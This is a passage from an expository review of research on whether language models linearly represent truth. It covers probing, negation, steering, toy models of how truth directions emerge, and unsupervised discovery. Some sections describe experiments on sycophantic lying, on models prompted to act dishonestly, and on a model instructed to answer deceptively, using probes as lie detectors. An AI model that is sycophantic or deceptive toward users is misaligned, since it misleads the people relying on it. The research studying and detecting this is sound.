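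Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results. On scientific facts, a topic left out of the training, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When the researchers negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations were in the test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes were right only 53% to 60% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training statements.

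A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect association between words. "Beijing" and "China" often occur together, and the statement that Beijing is in China is true. Adding "not" makes the statement false without changing the association, so a probe that detects association would be right about affirmative statements and wrong about their negations.

Another candidate is probability. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to a statement about a city's location has a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable endings in text that made no factual claims, and on statements like these the probes did worse than chance at identifying truth. By contrast, probes trained on comparisons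 such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were right more than 95% of the time about the meanings of Spanish words, in both of the larger models tested. Truth directions are therefore not just directions for probable text. (Why training on text should produce them is a further question. One possibility, which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, demonstrate in a very small model, is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements.)

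Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by describing truth in two dimensions instead of one. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but the opposite way round for negated statements. In simplified form, a probe that picks up some of each gives a statement the score

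> score = g·t + q·t·a

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The numbers g and q measure how much the probe picks up of the general direction and of the one that depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

When a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, a is always 1, so the two parts can't be told apart. Suppose the probe ends up with g = 1 and q = 3. True affirmative statements score 4 and false ones −4, so the probe separates them perfectly. But true negated statements score −2 and false ones 2, so it gets all of them wrong. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate the general direction. A classifier built this way classified 94% of simple statements correctly and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

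### Layers and harder statements

Most of this work looked at one or a few layers of a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four chat models, the largest with 9 billion weights. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

Probes trained on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were already almost perfect on new statements of that form at layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too.

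The two-dimensional account explains this change. At layer 7, the direction that depends on polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in processing when the model has only partly computed the effect of "not".

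This explanation of negation can't be complete, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have been easy to find. They used an older model, and their probes were neural networks, which can fit more complicated properties of the training statements than linear probes can.

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" can be judged by checking each city in turn, without counting, and probes classified such statements almost perfectly from fairly early layers. Statements about five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", require counting. A probe trained on five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them at layer 25, while a probe trained on two-city statements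 reached only 0.57.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes could detect the truth of equations only at later layers than the truth of facts about cities. At layer 25, probes trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. But the same probes did much worse on equations with two operations, and even worse on equations with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". A probe trained on equations with two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on equations with three.

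The poor scores on counting and long sums are hard to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these statements correctly when asked. If a model has not computed the sum by the time it reaches the full stop, it has no verdict for a probe to detect. The model might also represent the answer at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

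The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the direction in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Probes trained on two-operation equations reached 0.96 on facts about cities with such a question, much better than without one. The direction that researchers find when a model merely processes a sentence may therefore not be the one that matters when a user asks about that sentence.

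### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of statement in Llama 3.3 70B:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical facts, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical inferences
- facts within a fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- reports of conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information", labelled by whether the conduct is ethical

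Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. This is good evidence that all five share a property, but that property is broader than literal truth. Statements about what Frodo carried are not literally true, because he is fictional, and a report of good conduct can be false.

The same probes did little better than chance on two tests of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first test, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. This label records whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, so it measures honesty more than truth.

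The second test bears more directly on truth. Its prompt begins "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement follows. Because the user has asked for falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. With the labels reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked compliance with the request would score close to 1. The probes' score of 0.55 means they hardly separated true statements from false ones. Instructions and conversation can evidently disturb these directions, but how much they do so is a separate question.

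When the researchers trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement and lying together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of material had failed to find it. A failure of transfer does not rule out a general direction, but a probe that works on every kind of material it was trained on is weaker evidence for one than it seems. Suppose that truth in logic changed only the first activation in the list, and honesty toward a boastful user changed only the second. A probe that added the two activations would work for both, although nothing in the model would correspond to what they have in common. Ying and colleagues mention that their general direction could be such a combination. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is more convincing, because the probe was tested on a kind of statement it had not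 been trained on.

They think models have truth directions of every degree of generality. After they removed the general directions from the activations, new probes could still identify truth with high accuracy within a single kind of material, but were close to chance on other kinds. Post-training also changes how the directions relate to each other. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

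### How much the wording explains

A probe might do well because the wording of a statement predicts whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the statements, with no language model involved. These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of Marks and Tegmark's collections of statements, but they were right 97% to 99% of the time on the number comparisons, because a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, whatever number follows.

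A probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore shows little about the model. Testing it on other material is better, because cues of this kind do not carry over. Garg's wording classifiers, trained on number comparisons, correctly classified 49% of the Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes correctly classified 97%. When trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the wording classifiers were correct 50% of the time and the probes 96% to 99%.

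The probes did badly in two cases in Garg's comparison. In the first, a classifier trained on "larger than" statements can learn that a statement is true when it starts with a big number. It will then get every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the wording classifier did. The probe for LLaMA-2-13B was right on only 7% of these statements, so it had probably learned much the same cue, while the probe for the 70B model was right on 55%. In the second case, probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities correctly classified 75% of the negated ones in the 13B model and 37% in the 70B model.

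When a probe beats the wording classifier, the model must be contributing something, but that may not be a representation of truth. The model could encode which cities and countries go together, which the classifier has no information about, without distinguishing true from false. The results on negated translations are evidence against this explanation, because a probe that detected only association would get those wrong.

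Another worry is that truth directions exist only for sentences that resemble the training text. Haller and colleagues tested this with the altered statements they also used for P(True), such as those with typing errors. They trained new probes on each version, so poor results could not come from using a probe trained on other material. They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token (in natural logarithms). A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model's average loss is the same as it would be if each token were one of 20 equally likely options.

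Like P(True), the probes did worse as perplexity rose, but in Llama 3.1 8B the linear probes declined less steeply, with a slope of −0.43 against −0.64 for P(True). Larger size did not prevent the decline, which among the models compared was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and gentlest in Gemma 3 4B. Performance fell as much on statements from questions that the model answered correctly as on the rest. Negation did not reduce performance once the researchers had trained probes on negated statements, which suggests that the earlier failures came from the probes and not from the model.

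Haller and colleagues conclude that models have only shallow knowledge of many facts. Their results with typing errors do not quite establish this, because people also can't judge a statement once it is garbled enough. Their results with translation into French and Spanish are stronger evidence. Translation hardly changed the perplexity but badly damaged the separation between true and false statements, whereas a person who speaks both English and French would still know where Paris is after switching languages. However, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing how formal or colloquial medical questions were left the truth direction largely intact. Negation and a change to a different collection of questions caused real failures.

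### Information the model uses

A probe may extract a truth value from a model's activations even if the rest of the model never uses that value. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, though no part of the hand uses a record of the child's age. Herrmann and Levinstein's definition of an internal representation of truth requires that the model use the truth value in working out its output. To test for this, researchers change the activations, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes.

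Marks and Tegmark showed the model a statement about a Spanish word and asked for a verdict. While the model processed the end of a false statement, they added a truth direction to its activations, scaled so that the probe would take the average false statement for an average true one. They measured the result as

> effect = (PD after the change − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

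where PD is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If PD is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises the second figure to 0.5, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths.

A direction taken from statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. The model was therefore using something along this direction to judge whether statements were true, even on a topic that wasn't used to find it. The evidence is less specific to truth than it appears, because a direction that only separated probable from improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because the true statements about Spanish words were nearly always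 the more probable ones.

Subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones gave the directions with the largest effects. The weights of a standard linear probe had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although both methods classified the statements about equally well. To see how this can happen, suppose there are only two activations. The first is a truth signal (1 or −1) plus the length of the statement, and the second is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, leaving the truth signal. But pushing the activations along that probe's direction raises the first and lowers the second, so later layers receive activations that indicate a shorter statement as well as a truer one. Pushing along the difference between the averages changes only the first activation.

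Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, confirmed that this is the usual pattern. They compared a series of directions running from a good classifier to the difference between averages, at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three chat models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, steering favoured directions closer to the difference between averages than probing did. A weak effect from pushing along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use truth.

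A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe of the kind designed by Bürger and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a learned set of 16,384. Of the 200 features that mattered most to the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's choice changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

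However, the changes did not make the answers more accurate. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues seem to have removed support for answering "True", whether or not that was the right answer. This result is consistent with a marker that the model uses when it judges a statement, but a researcher cannot use that marker to make the model honest.

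Steering has had small effects on answers to open questions. Ying and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along truth directions specific to one kind of material increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.05. Steering along the general truth direction lowered the difference by 0.07. The researchers suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and steering along the direction for sycophancy alone lowered the difference even more. Where steering helped, it had the largest effect on questions for which the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and almost no effect on those for which it favoured the wrong one.

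Other attempts have had similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushing a model along one direction could make it refuse to answer, but pushing it along a direction for correctness showed no sign of supplying missing knowledge. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could detect truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect on the answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward a direction for "unknown". Where a model's wrong answers had varied between attempts, it declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Where it had repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points, and steering rarely corrected wrong answers.

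We would expect this if the direction encodes a judgment about whether a statement is true, and the facts themselves are stored elsewhere. Similarly, a pupil who is told that she named the wrong capital of Australia does not learn the right one from that correction.

### Whether anything corresponds to a proposition's truth

The experiments on simple statements contradict Mácha's claim that a model has nothing to mark as true or false. LLaMA-2-13B's internal state at the end of a statement depends on the preceding words and differs between true and false statements across unrelated topics. Changing that state changes whether the model calls the statement true or false. A single direction in the state can mark the truth of many statements, so the model doesn't need a separate place for each fact.

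The results do not show that a model stores facts separately, so they do not contradict Mácha's point about editing. Correcting the capital a model gives for Namibia could still change the one it gives for Russia, even if the same direction marks statements about both capitals as true.

These findings also do not establish that the property the probes detect is truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief with such statements.

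The evidence that models use the marker also comes mostly from prompts that ask for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE". A model asked for a short history of Spain doesn't have to give a verdict on each sentence, and may write the whole text without using the marker. The closest test is Ying and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, where the effects were small and the general truth direction made the answers slightly worse.

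## How predicting text can produce a representation of truth

Although the next-token objective does not refer to truth, training can favour a model that keeps track of truth if this helps it predict text. Suppose a web page begins "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax and that the Earth is". In most texts, the next word would more likely be "round" than "flat", but a writer who has just made one false claim may well make another. A model that can tell that the first claim is false can therefore predict the second one better, even though the two claims are about unrelated subjects.

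Ravfogel and colleagues, who use this example, call the general idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. The hypothesis is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They ask whether training on such text would be enough to give a model a truth direction, and how the model would compute it.

### Whether falsehoods occur together

As evidence for the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of texts in which each mention of an event is labeled by whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, of which 2.09% were of events that did not happen. If these were scattered at random, the chance that two mentions from the same text were both of events that did not happen would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

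This support is weaker than it seems. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled them for *MAVEN*, say they come from Wikipedia. A more important problem is that annotators judged each event only from the text, without outside knowledge, as Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-Fact*. If an article contains the sentence "The garrison did not surrender", the surrender is labelled as an event that did not happen, even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that some articles, such as one about a cancelled concert tour, mention more events that did not happen than others do, but not that false statements occur together.

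The hypothesis is plausible anyway, since encyclopedias are more accurate than conspiracy websites. But these figures do not measure how strong the effect is in the text that models learn from.

### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy world in which the hypothesis holds exactly. Every text in it has four tokens:

> x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each text, the program that generates it first draws a bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T is 1, both attributes are correct. If T is 0, the program picks both at random from all the attributes, which might give "France Lima Japan Oslo". The model receives the four tokens but not T.

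Consider a model that has memorized the correct attributes and must now predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction is

> P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

and (1 − ρ)/A for each of the other attributes, where A is the number of attributes. When A is large, the correct attribute gets a probability of about ρ. The loss is then about −log₂ ρ in true texts and −log₂[(1 − ρ)/A] in false ones, so on average it is about

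> −ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ)[log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ)]

A model that knows T can do better. In true texts it is certain of the answer and has no loss. In false texts it can only give every attribute a probability of 1/A, for a loss of log₂ A. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ A, and subtracting this from the expression above leaves

> gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the bit itself is.

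| Share of true texts, ρ | Gain from knowing the bit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The limit is a good approximation even for moderate numbers of attributes. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.8, the exact losses are about 2.52 bits without the hidden bit and 1.80 bits with it.

The model can work out the bit T from the first pair. If y is not the correct attribute of x, T must be 0. If y is correct, T is almost certainly 1, because a random draw picks the correct attribute only once in A times. The model can therefore get nearly all of the gain by checking the first pair against memory.

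When 99% of texts are true, knowing whether a text is true reduces the model's loss only slightly on average, and most of that reduction comes from the few false texts. A model that always gives the memorized attribute a probability of about 0.99 has a very large loss when the text says something else. Knowing whether the text is true reduces the loss by about 6.6 bits in each false text and by almost nothing in a true one.

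### How a match becomes a direction

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has a single layer. Its attention averages over the tokens so far, weighting them equally. The model then normalizes the resulting list of numbers by dividing it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that every list ends up with the same length. Most language models have a similar step.

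Training sets a matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average. Some entries in the list record which tokens the text contains, and others are scores for the next token. Writing e for entries of the first kind and u for entries of the second, W comes to have roughly this effect:

> W e(x) = −α e(x) + β u(g(x))
>
> W e(y) = α e(g⁻¹(y)) − β u(y)

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, and α and β are positive numbers. (The two lines can have different values of α and β, but using the same values keeps the example simpler.) "France" adds to the entry for "Paris" and subtracts from the entry for "France", while "Paris" does the opposite. After "France Paris", the two contributions cancel. After "France Lima", four numbers remain, one for each country and each capital.

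Suppose that α and β are both 3, that the next token is "Japan", and that we leave out some small terms for position. Attention divides each contribution by 3. "Japan" gives the score for "Tokyo" a value of 1, and one further entry, which marks the third place in the text, is also 1. After a true pair, these are the only entries that are not zero, so the list has a length of √2. After a false pair, the four leftover numbers are each 1 or −1, and the length is √6. Normalization then has the following effect:

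| | After "France Paris" | After "France Lima" |
|---|---|---|
| Length before normalization | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Entry for the third place | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Tokyo" | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Paris" | 0 | 0.41 |

Before normalization, the entry for the third place is 1 in every text, so it can't be used to tell true texts from false ones. After normalization, it is larger in true texts, so a linear probe can separate the two kinds with a threshold of 0.5 on this entry.

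Normalization also makes the prediction sharper after a true pair. The program turns the scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant, taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. In a world with 20 subjects and 20 attributes, where the constant is about 9.1, "Tokyo" gets a probability of 94% after "France Paris" but only 35% after "France Lima", where it ties with "Paris". The best possible prediction after a false pair would give each attribute 5%, so the mechanism achieves only part of the possible improvement.

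Normalization is essential here. Without it, the list after "France Paris" is the sum of one part that depends only on "France" and another that depends only on "Paris", so any linear score of the list is also such a sum. The scores of "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore have the same total as those of "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris", because both totals consist of the same four parts. So no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

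### Memorizing first, checking later

Ravfogel and colleagues designed this first model to be easy to analyse and fixed much of it in advance. They also trained small transformers in which every part could change, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and texts of which 99% were true. Training had two phases.

The model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of text, and then predicted them with near certainty in all texts, including the false ones. For several thousand more batches, a probe could not reliably separate true texts from false ones. A truth direction appeared quite suddenly at about 7,500 batches, after roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorized attribute a lower probability after a false pair.

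The order makes sense because a model must store a capital for France before it can compare "Lima" with it. The delay is probably long because knowing whether a text is true improves prediction only slightly when nearly all texts are true. The truth direction appeared even later when a larger share of texts was true, though it still appeared when 99.9% were.

The trained model's mechanism resembled the one in the analysis. Along the main axis of variation, the numbers for a subject and its correct attribute had opposite signs, so they nearly cancelled when averaged. Probes worked only after normalization.

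In this setting, the fully trained model developed a truth direction only when some of its training texts were false. This was surprising, because the theory predicted a truth direction even when every text was true, and the simplest model produced one. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that attention may explain the difference. If the first pair is always correct, it contains no information about the second, so a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore it.

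### From the toy world to language models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary sentences, using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims such as where people were born or what languages they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, such as a different language. They then paired true claims with true ones and false claims with false ones, with 99% of pairs true, and trained small transformers with up to nine layers on these pairs. These models also memorized the facts quickly and developed a truth direction later. By the end of training, probes could separate true pairs from false ones almost perfectly.

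This shows that the effect does not depend on four-token texts, but the researchers had again built the hypothesis into the training data. They also trained each model on only one kind of fact, so they did not test whether co-occurrence produces a direction that works across topics, as truth directions in large models can. One hidden bit is also too simple to account for all the truth directions Ying and colleagues found, some of which work for only one kind of material.

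Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on natural text, by having it complete claims about what language someone speaks after it had read other claims of the same kind. The log-probability of the correct answer was 1.52 lower after two false claims than after two true ones. This lowers the probability by a factor of about four and a half, for example from 90% to 20%.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but a simpler effect might explain part of it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied 26 models and found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more probable as a continuation, even if it is false. For example, a model that has just read "Tokyo is part of France" is more likely to repeat that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. Two false claims about languages might therefore lower the probability of the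 correct answer by making the languages they mention more probable. The comparison with true claims removes some of this effect, because true claims also mention languages. It would not remove all of it if the true claims named the correct answer more often, as they would if many people in the collection spoke the same language.

Ravfogel and colleagues also changed the activations in one layer of Llama 3 8B, pushing them from the average for false claims toward the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false claims. The result suggests that the truth direction affects how misleading text influences the model, which we would not expect from copying alone.

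Ravfogel and colleagues found less support for the details of the mechanism. Pythia 6.9B is a language model whose makers released copies saved at many points during training. At step 3,000 it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true had an AUROC of 0.59. At step 20,000 the figures were 66% and 0.75, and at the end of training they were 88% and 0.83. The probe continued to improve after memorization slowed, as in the toy world, but the change was gradual and the two phases overlapped. They suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training.

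Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization created the truth direction in Pythia, where the separation between true and false grew gradually over many layers. Larger models have parts that the one-layer model lacks, including small neural networks in each layer that can compare a subject with an attribute without normalization. So they present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and expect that there are others.

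Later work also suggests that large models do not progress steadily toward tracking truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the OLMo 3 models saved throughout pretraining. They showed each copy correctly labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. They then asked it about claims whose truth or falsity is surprising, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true.

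A model could label the first group correctly by judging what is true or what sounds true, but it could do well on the second group only by judging what is true. Performance on the second group rose and fell repeatedly during pretraining, while scores on ten standard tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affect which the model uses. They measured answers, not activations, so a truth direction might have persisted while the model's use of it varied.

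### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Text comes from many sources, such as newspapers, health agencies and conspiracy websites. Truthful sources tend to share other features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model groups such sources into a truthful persona, then infers which persona a new text fits and continues the text accordingly. The model could therefore connect a medical source that is right about vaccines with an economic source that is right about inflation, even if they never discuss the same subject.

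The first piece of evidence concerns Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from the activations at the end of the question, before Alpaca had written any of the answer. The predictions were better than guessing but not very good, scoring about 65% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Since Alpaca had not yet started its answer, the probe must have detected something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

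Further training provides a second piece of evidence. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions, then tested it on factually unrelated ones. For instance, learning that blood type does not affect personality cannot teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. The researchers judged 32% of the model's answers truthful before this training and 58% after. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the figure to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions also lowered it, to 15%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement.

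Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve by learning to answer "no". On a separate collection of misconceptions, the same training raised truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered them to 31%.

To control the training data completely, they built a toy world of arithmetic. Each equation begins with the name of a source, and each operation has a right and a wrong interpretation. In one version, some sources were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. A model trained on these equations predicted that a mostly truthful source would be right about an operation even when the training data had never paired the two. In the other version, each source was right about a different set of operations, and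 the model did not extend truthfulness to new cases in any consistent way. As in the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, the model learned something general about truth only when true statements tended to appear with other true statements in the training text.

The two accounts differ in how a model recognizes a truthful text. In the arithmetic world, the model can tell from the name of the source, and Joshi and colleagues expect real models to use features such as style. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all such clues from their toy world, so the model had to compare the text with what it had memorized. Real models can probably do both. But probes can separate true and false statements about cities that differ only in the names, which comparison with memory could explain and style can't.

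Style and source might still affect what a model memorizes. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) trained a model on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with other training texts about the same name, and those with the second never did.

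When the researchers later trained the model on new definitions alone, it used those with the first string more when answering questions. For example, if a definition with that string identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the model was more likely to answer that xyz had been a queen. The difference was small but consistent, and it came from ordinary next-token training. The facts a model checks a statement against may therefore depend partly on which sources have helped it predict other text.

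### The most frequent attribute and the true one

In the toy world, nothing makes Paris the correct attribute of France except that it follows "France" more often than any other attribute does. This would be so even if most texts were false. With 512 attributes and only 10% of texts true, "Paris" would follow "France" in about 10% of texts, and each other attribute in less than 0.2%. What Ravfogel and colleagues call truth is, as they acknowledge, agreement with what is frequent in the training data. (Whether that can stand in for truth in real models is a separate question.)

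The correct attribute is easy to find because the errors are random, so no single error occurs often. But many false beliefs are widely shared. People who are wrong about bats, for example, tend to be wrong in the same way.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with consistent ones. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every error his program could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

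When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. Models with up to 3 billion weights gave similar results. When a different false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, the share was 56%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. He concludes that the training objective provides no built-in "truth compass" in these settings.

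A common way of measuring such preferences would have exaggerated the effect. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution only with the one error the model had been trained on, the model favoured the correct one 87% of the time. When errors are random, the model spreads probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can easily be more probable than any one of them.

Consistent errors would also change what the hidden bit represents. Suppose false texts in the toy world always paired France with Lyon and Japan with Osaka. A model that distinguished true texts from false ones could then predict the second attribute with certainty in both. A model that didn't would have an average loss equal to the binary entropy of ρ, so the bit would reduce the loss by as much as before. But if half the texts were of each kind, nothing in them would mark one set of capitals as the true one.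 A probe could find a direction that separates the two kinds of text, but we would need to know the real capitals to tell which end to label "true".

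## Whether the representation tracks truth or what the context treats as true

"The city of Paris is in France" is a true sentence. It is also what most people say, what a helpful assistant would say, what a user expects to hear, and what graders reward in post-training. A direction in a model's activations that separates such sentences from false ones could be following any of these properties instead of truth. To find out which, researchers need cases in which they come apart:

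- **Being widely said.** Many people say that bats are blind, but it is false. Researchers can also change what a model has seen people say, by training it further on documents that repeat a falsehood.
- **Being what the current speaker would say.** A model playing a flat-earther denies that the Earth is a globe.
- **Being what the user expects.** A user who has announced that the capital of Australia is Sydney expects the model to agree. In Ying and colleagues' tests of this kind, probes for factual truth did little better than chance.
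- **Being the answer that training rewarded.** Post-training rewards right answers, but also answers that follow instructions. The two come apart when only a wrong answer follows the instructions.

### Searching without labels

One early hope was that logic could pick out truth from its rivals, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues relied on this idea to find a truth direction without labels. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe on the activations to minimize the average of

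> [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two answers. The first term is zero when the outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these conditions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question containing the letter "m", such as "Are cats mammals?", and the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero, although its outputs would not depend on the correct answers.

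The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method and two other ways of finding structure without labels, using film reviews and a model called Chinchilla. With ordinary prompts, the probes learned whether a review was positive. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word.

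In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion, again random, of Alice, an expert on reviews. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, so the result does not establish that the model represents what Alice thinks.

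These methods find the most prominent feature, which may not be truth. Labels solve most of this problem, and a probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout these experiments. But labels cannot separate truth from a property that accompanies it in every training example.

### When the speaker is a flat-earther

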